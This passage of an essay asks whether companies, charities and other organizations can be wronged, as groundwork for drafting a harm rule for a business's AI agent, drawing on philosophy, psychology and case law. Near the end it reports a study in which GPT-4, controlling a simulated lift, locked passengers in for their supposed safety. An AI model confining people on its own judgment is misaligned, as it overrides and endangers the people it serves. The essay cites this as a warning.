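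Raz's account of collective rights leads to a similar answer. He thought that people's shared interest could impose a duty on others even when no single person's interest would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways does not oblige the city to build them, but the combined interest of all its pedestrians might. Some philosophers object to counting numbers this way because they think rights should protect individuals from being outweighed by larger groups. This objection is weaker here because the only duty at issue is not to steal.

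A harder case involves two listed companies with the same investors, who hold equal fractions of each through index funds. If one company's agent takes £1 million from the other, the investors lose on one holding exactly what they gain on the other, so there are no small losses to add up. A defender can still say that everyone benefits from living where property is secure, and that thefts like this one undermine that security. This is a good answer, but it commits the developer to protecting every firm's property for the sake of people, without checking who loses in each case.

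### Purposes that no living member holds

Charities and universities raise a different difficulty. Imagine a college that holds a seventeenth-century bequest for the upkeep of manuscripts in a language nobody there can read. Its present members find the manuscripts a nuisance. An agent tricks the college into selling them, at a fair price, to a buyer who will pulp them. The members are pleased with the money and the donor is long dead, but the agent seems to have wronged someone or something.

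The most natural reply is that the harm falls on human beings further away, such as scholars elsewhere or people not yet born who might learn the language. This reply covers most universities and charities, which exist to benefit people outside them. It fails only if nobody would ever have read the manuscripts.

Macklem and Gardner offer a way to handle that remaining case. They ask whether James Joyce was justified in writing *Finnegans Wake*, a notoriously obscure novel, when a sequel to his popular *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* would have pleased far more readers. They argue that if the book's own value justified him, then a thing's value need not be proportional to how much it serves anyone's interests, though it must still have the potential to contribute to human lives. The manuscripts might be valuable in the same sense even if they never benefit anybody. But destroying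 them would then be a loss that harms no person, and a rule against harming persons would not prevent it. The developer would need a second rule, about destroying valuable things.

Scolnicov takes a stricter view, applying her argument to charities as well as businesses. Her argument depends on their not being human, rather than on whether they seek profit.

A critic could say that the college has interests of its own, which its members merely share. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a football club that aims to win. A player dropped for playing badly would rather play, but as a member he shares the club's interest in dropping him, and his interest follows from the club's. A defender can accept this and still deny that losing matches makes anything worse off except the people who care about the club.

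That answer works less well for the college, where nobody cares. English law protects charitable purposes even then, since the Attorney General can go to court to enforce them. But once a purpose stops being useful, a court or the regulator, the Charity Commission, can redirect the money to a similar one. This suggests that the law values these purposes largely for the good they do people.

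## The view that organizations can be wronged in their own right

On a simpler account of the manuscripts, the agent wronged the college by tricking it into acting against its purpose, however pleased its members were. People who take this view think that some organizations are more than their members and more than a legal convenience, so an agent can owe an organization something that it does not owe to any human being.

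In the later nineteenth century, the German legal historian Otto von Gierke developed what lawyers call real-entity theory, or realism. He rejected the fiction theory and held that guilds, towns and associations are real persons with wills of their own, which the law merely recognizes. He compared a group's officers to parts of a body. When a board signs a lease within its powers, the company has signed it, just as a person grasps something when their hand does. The theory also had a political use, since a state that did not create a guild's personality has less claim to abolish it.

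Chesterman notes that realism has appealed more to theorists and sociologists than to legislators and judges. Its comparison of organizations to living bodies probably made it less persuasive. Most recent philosophers who defend something like Gierke's conclusion have dropped that comparison and look instead at how organizations make decisions.

### French and the bribed executive

Peter French's "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) is the best-known early attempt. French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes this structure as an organization chart and rules for making corporate decisions. The structure combines what many individuals intend and do into one corporate decision.

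French's example was the oil company Gulf joining a uranium cartel. Suppose one executive votes to join because someone bribed him. The bribe explains his vote, but Gulf is the one that joined the cartel. If the executives followed the company's procedures and the decision fits its policies, then Gulf had its own reason for joining, such as profit, regardless of why each executive voted for it.

Velasquez thought this was only a way of talking. In Fourie's summary, he argued that actions always begin with a company's members, and that the company at most shapes and carries out what they intend. He later distinguished the intentions of human beings, which are real because a conscious mind holds the belief or purpose, from "as-if" intentions, which are the only kind a group has. People attribute these to the group by analogy or because the law tells them to.

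List and Pettit drew attention to cases where a company's opinion differs from that of most of the people who run it. Without such cases, it is hard to answer Velasquez.

### Three directors and an oven

Suppose the bakery company's three directors are the owner, the head baker and an accountant. They have agreed that the company should buy a safety guard for its oven if and only if the oven is dangerous and the guard would make it safe.

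| | Is the oven dangerous? | Would the guard work? | Should the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head baker | Yes | No | No |
| Accountant | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each director's are consistent. Most directors think the oven is dangerous, and most think the guard would work. The agreed policy therefore implies that the company should buy the guard, but most directors think it should not.

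If the board voted only on the last question, it would refuse the guard by two votes to one, but no reason for refusing would have majority support. If it instead voted on the first two questions and used the policy to answer the third, the company would buy the guard even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. With a third condition, such as that the company can afford the guard, the company could buy a guard that no director thinks it should buy. This would happen if each director rejected a different condition, because all three conditions would then pass by two votes to one.

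The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described the problem in courts with several judges, and Pettit named the general version the discursive dilemma. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining members' opinions can always produce complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent opinions the members may have, treats the members equally, and settles every question in the same way from their opinions on that question alone. In *Group Agency* (2011) they concluded that an organization can stay consistent only if its position on some questions can depart from what its members think about them. An organization that does this consistently is a group agent, with beliefs and aims that can differ from its members'.

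Velasquez could accept everything in the table, because the directors' votes still determine what the company concludes, and the directors chose the procedure. But the dilemma refutes the idea that "the company believes" always means "most of its directors believe".

List still holds that corporations are agents. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes treating something as a choice-making agent only if that explains its behaviour clearly better than a mechanical description would. A thermostat fails this test, but corporations do better, since economists routinely explain what firms do by assuming that they choose among options to make a profit. He thinks corporations arguably even have free will, meaning that they have goals, have alternatives to choose from and control what they do. In his view, moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, and consciousness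 is a separate matter.

### From acting to being wronged

All of this concerns whether an organization can act and deserve blame for what it does. Whether someone can wrong the organization is a separate question, and a rule against harming persons depends on that question.

French moved straight from the first claim to the second when he gave corporations the rights of moral persons. Tom Donaldson tried to separate the two claims. According to *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs*, he held that corporations should answer for their wrongs because they are moral agents, but that they lack many of the rights of persons because they are not moral persons.

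Critics of corporate agency doubt that the two claims can be separated. In *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?*, Hasnas starts from the principle that everyone subject to the law is entitled to vote, which he attributes to most liberal theorists of democracy. Anything with autonomy, normative judgment and self-control is subject to the law. If Pettit is right that corporations have all three, they are entitled to vote. Hasnas calls this a paradox in the theory of corporate moral agency.

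Hess (2013), in *If You Tickle Us*, rejects this kind of inference, although she is one of the firmest believers in corporate agency. She argues that even highly sophisticated moral agency does not make a corporation the kind of person that has human rights, because those rights protect beings who are vulnerable to experiences such as hunger and humiliation. A company cannot go hungry, even when it wants money and fails to get it.

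Her later work could nevertheless be used to argue for the step she resists. In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), she argues that a firm without consciousness can give itself moral principles and treat its own "humanity" as an end in itself. In Kant's ethics, humanity in this sense is the capacity to set ends by reason, and nobody may treat it merely as a means. If a firm has that capacity, it is not obvious why the firm should respect it but outsiders need not. *Business Firms as Moral Agents* (2022) answers on Kantian grounds that firms are derivative agents, not ends in themselves, and so do not have basic moral rights.

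The philosopher Kenneth Silver takes the step openly. He argued in 2019 that anyone who credits corporations with beliefs, aims and reasons should accept that they deserve some moral consideration for their own sake. He considered five accounts of what earns a being such consideration, and argued that corporations, as these philosophers describe them, satisfy each one:

- **Having ends.** An investment may pay off only after every present shareholder has sold, the staff have left and new customers have replaced the old. It is good for the company even if it benefits none of those people.
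- **Practical reasoning.** A company that decides what to do in the light of its aims is already reasoning about them.
- **Caring.** A company can hold to certain values when it hires, invests and advertises, which Silver thinks is enough even without emotions.
- **Pleasure and pain.** A company that loses money may lay off staff and rush into bad projects, so it may have a state that functions as pain does.
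- **Consciousness.** Silver admits that he cannot prove companies are conscious. He thinks human beings are badly placed to rule it out, and that too much is at stake to assume they are not.

The argument is aimed at people who already believe in corporate agency, and they can avoid its conclusion by rejecting the first three accounts and insisting that feeling is required. The last two items are the weakest part of the argument. A firm that lays off workers is responding to its losses, but responding to losses is not the same as feeling them. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively argues that group agents are not conscious. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system's parts work together as a whole. The neurons in a brain are far more tightly connected than the employees of a firm.

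The view would be safer to defend without claiming that companies feel anything. Anand Vaidya's reply to Silver, *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (2025), does this by tracing their moral standing to intelligence tied to preferences. A defender of this position can agree that only something that can fare badly can suffer harm, and add that a company fares badly when its aims fail. The remaining disagreement with the welfare argument is about whether a frustrated aim matters if nobody feels the frustration, and no fact about how companies work seems able to settle that.

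Promises are perhaps the best evidence for the view. In *Group agents and moral status* (2021), Adam Lovett and Stefan Riedener imagine someone who contracts to set up a graduate programme for the University of Oxford and then does nothing. The vice-chancellor's complaint that he has wronged the university sounds natural. No member of staff or student, acting alone, could have released him from the promise, but the university could have done so through its procedures. Whoever can waive a claim usually holds it, which suggests that he wronged the university and not just its staff and students. Lovett and Riedener deny, however, that organizations have a weighty right to life, as people do.

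List and Pettit are more cautious still. They accept that organizations can make commitments and answer for them, but deny that group agents should have rights equal to those of human beings. This is because they assume that groups lack whatever makes human beings distinctively valuable, such as the right kind of sentience. Silver objects that they do not argue for this assumption, but most readers will probably find it easier to believe than anything he offers against it.

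### How people judge companies

Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people think of companies as having minds. In experiments published in 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary Acme Corporation from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* reports that five sentences about beliefs, intentions and similar states, such as Acme intending to release a product, averaged between 5.2 and 6.6, while five about experiences, such as great joy or excruciating pain, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7.

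In another experiment, "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" received an average rating of 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" received only 2.8. Saying that the company was upset about a court ruling averaged 5.3, while saying that it was "feeling upset" averaged 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will attribute thoughts to a company but not conscious feelings. The fact that a company does not look human does not fully explain this. When they asked whether a chair that a sorceress had given a mind could feel happy or sad, the average answer was 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme.

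Sytsma and Machery repeated the main experiment with 51 people and found a similar pattern. Sentences about thoughts averaged 5.6 or more and "excruciating pain" averaged 1.6, although a "sudden urge" to advertise online reached 4.0. But they doubted the explanation, since people with no view about consciousness may still find a joyful company odd because it cannot smile or laugh. Another 22 people rated sentences about behaviour, giving 6.2 to Acme suing a rival and 1.2 to Acme eating a burrito.

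The wording was also flawed. The sentences about regret and being upset mentioned a decision or a ruling, while the versions with "feeling" did not. When later researchers balanced the sentences, they no longer found the difference, so people may accept corporate feelings more readily when they know what the feelings are about.

Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier's *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014) reports four experiments on moral reactions. In one, an online experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too?*, participants read a story in which a company or an individual entrepreneur either stole customers' information or was forced into bankruptcy by a crime. They then rated their anger at the thief or their sympathy for the victim on a five-point scale. Companies provoked anger when they stole but received less sympathy than individuals when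 they were victims, partly because participants thought companies less able to suffer.

The sympathy gap disappeared when the participants were senior executives or when the researchers described Google in human terms. Participants felt more sympathy and less anger toward a sports team than toward companies. *Feeling empathy for organizations* points out that people also feel less concern for groups of human beings than for one person, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with corporate minds.

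For someone drafting a rule, these studies suggest that readers will easily accept that a company can be deceived, because they already talk about what companies believe, but may hesitate over "hurting" one. Readers told to avoid harming persons may also overlook a bankrupt company. Both points are extrapolations, because none of these experiments asked participants to interpret a rule. Low sympathy for a company also doesn't mean that people would permit a crime against it, since someone can feel nothing for a bank and still think it wrong to rob it.

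The studies cannot show whether companies have moral status. Describing Google in human terms changed how people felt about it, but Google itself was the same. Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person* reports that the public sees some businesses as more human than others, and that this affects how much people trust them. If such impressions determined moral status, a company with a friendly mascot would deserve more protection than a supplier without one.

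### Damages for a company's uncertainty

Courts have had to decide whether a company can suffer anything besides financial loss. The leading European case is *Comingersoll S.A. v. Portugal* (2000), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. In October 1982 Comingersoll, a Portuguese company, went to court in Lisbon to collect on eight unpaid bills of exchange (written promises or orders to pay) worth about 6.8 million escudos. More than seventeen years later the case was still pending, and the Court found that Portugal had violated the company's right to a hearing within a reasonable time.

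Comingersoll asked for 20 million escudos for its financial loss and 5 million for non-financial loss. The judges refused the first sum because the Lisbon case was still undecided. Portugal opposed the second, arguing that such awards compensate for anxiety and mental stress, which only human beings feel.

All seventeen judges voted to award 1.5 million escudos, about €7,500, for the non-financial loss. They reasoned that a right must be effective in practice, and that money was the main remedy they could give. They counted harm to a company's reputation, uncertainty in planning and disruption of its management as non-financial losses, along with, to a lesser degree, the anxiety and inconvenience caused to its managers.

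Judge Rozakis, joined by three colleagues, agreed with the award but not with counting the managers' anxiety. He called the company "an independent living organism", a phrase that fits Gierke's view, and argued that it could suffer because it had attributes of its own, such as a reputation. The other thirteen judges did not go so far. They referred to the inconvenience and uncertainty that the delay had caused the company, "its directors and shareholders", so someone who thinks only human beings matter could accept most of their reasoning.

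The case is therefore good evidence that a legal system can recognize non-financial harm to a company, but weaker evidence that companies have interests apart from people's. The judges also had a reason that moral philosophers do not have, since the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows non-governmental organizations to complain as victims. The European Court of Human Rights still makes such awards to companies, most recently in *Theo National Construct S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2026), which concerned a violation of property rights. But in *Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete and Index.hu Zrt v. Hungary*, the court distinguished a company's commercial reputation from an individual's reputation, which can affect that individual's dignity.

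### Which organizations count

If the bakery's three directors run it as they did in the example of the oven guard, it is a group agent, and the bread chain's agent can wrong it. Stealing £20,000 from its account wrongs the company, even if the company is insolvent and nobody can work out which human beings bear the loss. The false story about rats also wrongs it by ruining its reputation and its plans. The company is then a victim in addition to the human beings who lost £900,000, although counting it does not increase that sum. Similarly, on this view, a listed company that steals from another with the same investors wrongs the company it robs, although no investor is poorer.

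The answer changes if the owner makes every decision herself. The company is still a legal person, but its beliefs and aims are hers, and a board of one can never face the discursive dilemma, so List and Pettit's argument doesn't make the company a separate agent. Stealing from it may wrong the owner or the bank, but not the company itself. The number of affected persons therefore falls from 43 to 42, assuming the bank has a working board. Aron Salomon's company, which he controlled almost completely, would probably not have counted either.

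The protected class therefore differs from the one in the statutes. It excludes shell companies that exist only on paper and includes clubs and partnerships that make decisions by settled rules, whether or not the law treats them as persons. A well-organized smuggling ring would qualify too, just as individual smugglers are persons who can be wronged.

An outsider can rarely apply this test. The chain's agent can look up the bakery's directors in a public register, but it can't learn there whether the owner ever listens to them. A developer who holds this view would probably tell the agent to treat every registered company as able to be wronged, and accept that the rule will sometimes protect a company that fails the test.

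## The view that a rule should name interests, not persons

The views so far disagree about who or what belongs in the protected class. A fourth view is that the drafter should first decide which interests to protect, such as life, property or reputation, and only then ask who has each one. This is because legal personality is a collection of separate rights and duties, and an entity can have some of them without the others.

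### Dewey and the dry wine

The classic argument comes from the American philosopher John Dewey. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926), he wrote that in law "person" means whatever the law makes it mean. To call a company a person is only to say that it has the rights and duties that courts find it to have. He compared people who draw further conclusions from what "person" means in psychology or morals to someone who hears a wine called dry and expects it to have the properties of dry solids.

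He distinguished defining a thing by its inner nature from defining it by its effects, and he preferred the second approach for law. Companies act differently depending on which rights and duties they have, whereas a tree would behave the same way whatever rights and duties it had. Once lawyers have established such facts, whether to call companies "persons" is a question about words.

Dewey used history to show that people had drawn opposite conclusions from the same theories of personality. He traced the fiction theory to Pope Innocent IV, who reasoned in the thirteenth century that an organization of clergy had neither a body nor a will, so the Church could excommunicate only its individual members, not the group. Centuries later the theory helped businesses, because a fictitious being could escape some obligations that courts enforced against human beings. Some people called trade unions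 real persons to make them pay damages, and others did so to protect them from outside control. Dewey wanted lawyers to settle each dispute about rights and duties without relying on a general theory of personality.

He was writing about how courts reason, but his advice suits a drafter even better, because a court has to work with the word "person" if the legislature used it, while the developer of the bread chain's agent can choose another word.

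### Taking the bundle apart

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki developed a detailed version of this idea, the bundle theory, in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019). *Legal Personhood* (2023) explains why he rejects the usual definition of a legal person as anything that holds rights or duties. Enslaved people in the American South could appeal against criminal convictions, and animal welfare laws plausibly give animals rights, yet lawyers generally classify neither group as legal persons.

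Kurki compares personality to ownership, which is also a bundle of separate rights and duties. Some parts of the bundle are passive, so even a baby can have them, including protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property, immunity from being owned, and the right to have someone sue on one's behalf. The active parts, such as making contracts and answering for crimes, require an ability to act. A legal person has many of these parts but not necessarily all, and there is no exact number at which personality begins.

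His analysis of Finnish criminal law shows why this matters for a rule against harm. He distinguishes having one's interests protected from being able to commit a crime, consent to an act that would otherwise be a crime, or take part in the trial as a victim. He counts four protected groups: human beings, artificial persons, foetuses and animals. The criminal law protects foetuses and animals even though they are not normally legal persons.

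In *Shaving Ockham* (2021), Fasel objects that Kurki's theory is needlessly complicated. If personality simply means having fundamental rights, which other people's interests cannot easily override, then animals lack it because their existing rights are weak. This is a good objection to Kurki's definition, but it makes little difference to a drafter, because both scholars accept that the law can protect an interest without making its holder a person.

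Kurki's theory, however, still leaves the question of who matters. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), a chapter of his book, he argues that idols and bodies of water are not legal persons, whatever a legislature declares, because they have no ultimate value and so nobody can owe them a duty. Some human groups can hold rights, he says, because they are shared projects of human beings. A drafter who lists interests may therefore still have to decide whether a river has any.

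In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues would decide what counts as a person by asking what is useful. They describe personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations", including what the entity owes others and what others owe it, that a community confers on something, often to solve a practical problem. "Addressable" means that people can identify the entity, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations.

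Leibo and colleagues give the example of a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay for damage it caused, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Nobody has to think that the ship is conscious. They suggest similar treatment for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A court could seize the agent's money without giving the agent a vote or deciding whether it has a mind. Their example of the opposite need is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has been a legal person since 2017 and for which the important question is what people owe the river.

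The weakness of this approach is that an arrangement can be useful to a community and terrible for the people it leaves out. Leibo and colleagues mention that Aristotle excluded women and slaves from the persons who could take part in a city's political life. They could reply that communities decide partly through campaigns to include such people. But a rule against harm should protect people even while those campaigns are failing. The objection is weaker for companies, unless one thinks that organizations can be wronged in their own right.

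### Which acts the law forbids against whom

The table roughly shows what the law commonly protects. The columns for rivers and idols apply to countries where they are legal persons. "Indirectly" means protection comes through human representatives or through laws with another purpose.

| Act | Human being | Company | Government | River | Idol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | Yes | No | No | No | No |
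| Injure physically | Yes | No | No | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Steal from | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Defame | Yes | Yes, with limits | Not in Britain | No | No |
| Deceive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Coerce | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Discriminate against | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No |

Pollution laws protect rivers and vandalism laws protect the image of a god, but neither treats the damage as a bodily injury. A thief can steal money from a river only where the law lets the river own money. Deceiving or coercing an organization means deceiving or coercing the people who act for it, and courts have developed separate doctrines about when that counts as doing so to the organization. In 2015 a British appeal tribunal allowed a company to claim that a law firm had discriminated against it because of the age of the solicitor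 behind it.

Companies and governments get different answers in the table even though both can be legal persons. The difference is clearest for defamation.

### The reputations of companies and councils

Under the *Defamation Act 2013*, which applies mainly in England and Wales, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A body that trades for profit must also show that the harm has caused it, or is likely to cause it, serious financial loss. According to the government's explanatory notes, even before the Act such bodies could not claim for injured feelings and in practice usually had to show a loss.

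The false story about rats in the bakery easily passes this test because it destroyed a business worth £1 million. If the story had embarrassed the company for a week without reducing its sales, the company would have no claim. The owner might still have one if readers took the story to be about her. A charity running a non-profit bakery would have to show serious harm to its reputation, but not serious financial loss. Parliament therefore protects a trading company's reputation largely as a source of income.

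Public authorities have no such claim. In September 1989 *The Sunday Times* published articles about share deals involving Derbyshire County Council's pension fund, and the council sued for libel. In *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers Ltd and Others* (1991), the trial judge held that the council could sue, following an 1894 case about a coal company that a newspaper had accused of neglecting its workers. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and the council appealed.

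The House of Lords gave the final ruling in *Derbyshire County Council v. Times Newspapers Ltd* (1993), against the council. The Independent reported that Lord Keith drew on American law and warned that the threat of libel actions has a "chilling effect" on critics. He also doubted that the council had a reputation of its own to lose, because the public tends to judge the party that controls it. The council could answer its critics in debate, and any politician or official whom the articles defamed could sue personally.

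The Lords asked how letting councils sue would affect public criticism, which is close to the method Dewey recommended. They did not need to deny that the council was a legal person. The trial judge had reasoned from the precedent about a company and reached the opposite result.

The ban has survived at least one challenge. After the Localism Act 2011 gave councils broad new powers, a law firm advised Rutland County Council that it could now sue for defamation. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts will still say councils cannot bring defamation actions, claims minister* reports that the minister, Lord McNally, disagreed because the 1993 ruling rested on public policy. But the ban is easy to get around. Harris, writing for Index on Censorship, names three councils that used public money to fund employees' libel claims. The law firm Bevan Brittan explains that people who run a public body can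 sue if the words affect their private reputations as well as their official duties.

### The bakery agent's rule, rewritten

A developer who accepts this view could replace "must not harm, deceive or coerce any person" with a list. The agent must not:

1. kill, injure or confine a human being;
2. take, damage or misuse property, money or data that belongs to someone else, including an organization;
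3. publish a false statement that is likely to do serious damage to the reputation of a human being or a business;
4. use a falsehood to get anyone to act, including anyone acting for an organization;
5. use an unlawful threat to get anyone to act, including anyone acting for an organization;
6. reveal private information about a human being.

Some legislatures have started to describe dangerous AI behaviour in a similar way. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, point to laws in California and New York on the most advanced models. These laws refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, and each of those crimes has its own class of victims.

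The list settles several cases that were hard for the other views. Moving £20,000 out of the bakery's account breaks item 2, even if the company is insolvent and nobody can work out who bears the loss. So does a theft between two companies with identical investors. The story about rats breaks item 3. Posing as a hotel to learn the bakery's prices breaks item 4, as does tricking the college into selling its manuscripts. The agent doesn't need to know whether the bakery's owner listens to her fellow directors.

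The agent may still undercut the bakery's prices and hire its head baker, since no item forbids either. This is an advantage over the original rule, which gave the agent no way to tell ordinary competition from harm. The threat to stop buying from the flour mill is less clear, but item 5 would probably allow it, because taking one's business elsewhere is usually lawful. A developer who thinks the threat is wrong would need different wording.

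A rule that names interests still raises some questions about persons. "Belongs to someone else" assumes that the law has decided who can own things. Item 3 follows English law in covering businesses but not councils. A developer might reasonably want to add councils, because the Lords were worried about lawsuits, and forbidding an AI agent to spread falsehoods about a council would not expose journalists to lawsuits. But an agent that refused to help anyone criticize a council, in case some detail was wrong, could also discourage criticism.

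### What a list leaves out

A list protects only the interests its author thought of. Suppose the agent calls the bakery all day with genuine questions about bread, so that customers cannot get through. The agent has told no lies, made no threats and taken nothing. None of the six items clearly forbids this, but the original ban on harm probably did.

General words carry the opposite risk. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A passenger told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple later got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety. It eventually released them, reasoning that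 keeping them locked in might do more harm than good.

A ban on confining people would have prevented this, but someone writing rules for a bread company could easily have left it out.

Legislators often deal with this problem by ending a list with a general phrase, which lawyers usually limit to things of the same kind as those listed. The developer could add that the agent must not harm anyone in any comparable way. This would probably stop the telephone calls without banning cheap bread, but it would bring back the question of who "anyone" is, though only for cases that the list does not cover.

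### How consistently models apply written rules

He and colleagues also measured how much AI models disagree about what written rules require. They took 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and reworded each as a statement of what a reply must do. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether each reply in a sample from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, complied with each rule.

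In a sample of 1,000 conversations, at least one model disagreed with the others more than half the time on 20 of the 56 rules. Disagreement was above 85 percent for some rules, including one that required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

The researchers used entropy to measure how much the judges disagreed. If a share *p* of the judges finds that a reply complies, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the judges split evenly. A four-to-one split scores about 0.72.

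The researchers then wrote 12 interpretive instructions for the models, based on methods that judges use, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. They tested these on 5,000 conversations with the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For every rule, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

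Without instructions on how to interpret the text, the models mostly preferred broad readings. Their judgments differed most from those they gave under the "omitted case" instruction, which says that a text does not cover what it leaves out. Models may therefore fill gaps in a list more readily than a strict lawyer would, which makes the list safer but less predictable.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues changed the rules. One model judged replies under each of the 12 instructions in turn, while a smaller model proposed new wordings to reduce the disagreement. One of the five most ambiguous rules in this test was a list of interests: "respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights, and rights of association". Its average entropy was 0.345. The best revision kept all six interests but replaced "respect everyone's" with "not infringe upon anyone's", and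 the entropy fell to 0.096.

A rule's clarity therefore depends on its verb as well as the interests it names. A prohibition seems easier to apply than an instruction to respect something. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, a model that only has to avoid infringing privacy may protect it less than one that has to respect it.

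The results are limited because the judges were much weaker than today's leading models, and some of the disagreement may come from applying rules to conversations that had little to do with them. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments can still differ from what the rule's writer intended. They did not compare a rule about "persons" with a list of interests, but the bakery's developer could use their method to do so. The developer could give several models both versions of the rule, along with the cases of the rats, the telephone calls and the cheap bread, and see which version they apply as intended.

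## Whether outcompeting, bankrupting or dissolving a firm harms it

A rule against harm is harder to apply to a price cut than to a false story about rats. Suppose the chain's agent cuts the price of a loaf and a third of the bakery's customers leave. The agent has made the bakery worse off. But if the rule counted every such setback as harm, the agent couldn't do its job, and the bakery couldn't win its customers back, because the chain would then lose them. The rule would in effect give the customers to whichever firm reached the market first.

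### Setbacks and wrongs

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two senses of "harm". In one sense, anything that sets back a person's interests harms her, including a flood or a better competitor. In the other, one person harms another by wronging her, which means violating her rights without justification or excuse. Feinberg thought that when the law forbids harm, it should mean only wrongs that also set back an interest. Someone who walks across a farmer's field without damaging anything may wrong the farmer but hardly sets back his interests. Taking a bakery's customers by selling cheaper bread does set back the bakery's interests, but is not usually considered a wrong.

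This helps only if the bakery has no right to its customers. John Stuart Mill had already argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that competitors have no such right. He acknowledged that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. But he thought mankind does better when people pursue their aims undeterred by this kind of suffering, so society gives disappointed competitors no legal or moral right to be spared it. Society should interfere only with methods of winning that the general interest cannot allow, which he listed as "fraud or treachery, and force".

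Mill's argument implies a baseline, which is the situation an outcome is compared with to decide whether it is a harm. The bakery's baseline is what it would sell if its rivals competed without fraud or force, rather than what it sells now. By this measure, losing customers to a rival's cheaper loaf does not harm the bakery, because it was not entitled to keep them, but losing them to a false story about rats does.

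Mill's argument for letting the losers of competition suffer works only as long as competition is good for people in general.

### Where courts draw the line

English judges took a position close to Mill's in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*, which the House of Lords decided in December 1891. In 1884, shipowners in the China trade had formed a "Conference" to regulate freight rates. The Spectator reported that Mogul belonged to the Conference at first, but the other members excluded it in 1885. The remaining members gave a 5 percent rebate to customers who shipped only with them. When Mogul sent ships to collect cargo, they sent more ships and underbid it, and they threatened to drop any agent who worked for Mogul.

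Mogul sued for conspiracy and lost in every court. Lord Coleridge, the trial judge, remarked that trade is limited, so what one man gains another loses. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen listed what a trader may not do to a rival, including fraud, intimidation and obstruction, and found that the Conference had done none of them. Lord Esher dissented because he thought the members had cut their rates further than any purpose of trade required, to interfere with Mogul's business. In the House of Lords, Lord Bramwell asked what could be unfair if it was neither forcible nor fraudulent.

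Modern competition statutes would forbid the Conference's agreement, so *Mogul* is a poor guide to what cartels may do. But the judges' reluctance to decide what counts as fair has lasted. In the House of Lords' *OBG Limited and others v. Allan and others* (2007), Lord Hoffmann said the courts should enforce only "basic standards of civilised behaviour in economic competition" and leave the rest to Parliament. A firm commits the tort (civil wrong) of causing loss by unlawful means if it intentionally causes a rival loss by acting unlawfully against a third party in a way that interferes with that party's freedom to deal with the rival.

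Hoffmann's clearest example of intended loss is from 1790, when the master of the *Othello*, a ship trading off West Africa, fired a cannon to drive away a canoe that was coming to trade with a competing ship. He may have had nothing against his competitor, but he intended the competitor's loss as a means of keeping the trade for himself. Someone who merely foresees a loss does not intend it. When civil servants strike for higher pay and an abattoir cannot get its export certificates as a result, the strikers have not intended the abattoir's loss.

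English law generally ignores a competitor's motive. American courts have sometimes disagreed, most famously in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909). Edward Tuttle, a village barber, alleged that Cassius Buck, a rich banker, had set up a rival barber shop solely to ruin him. Justice Elliott accepted that luring customers away with lower prices is normally fair. But he held that a man commits a wrong, which Elliott compared to highway robbery, if he opens a rival business only to drive out a competitor, regardless of his own losses, and means to close it once he has succeeded.

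Despite its broad language, the court decided only that Tuttle's complaint could proceed, not that Buck had done what Tuttle alleged. Elliott thought the complaint inadequate because it did not allege that Buck was running the shop at a loss or planned to close it. Without those allegations, he saw only an ordinary business that had beaten a weaker one. The other justices in the majority let the case go ahead anyway.

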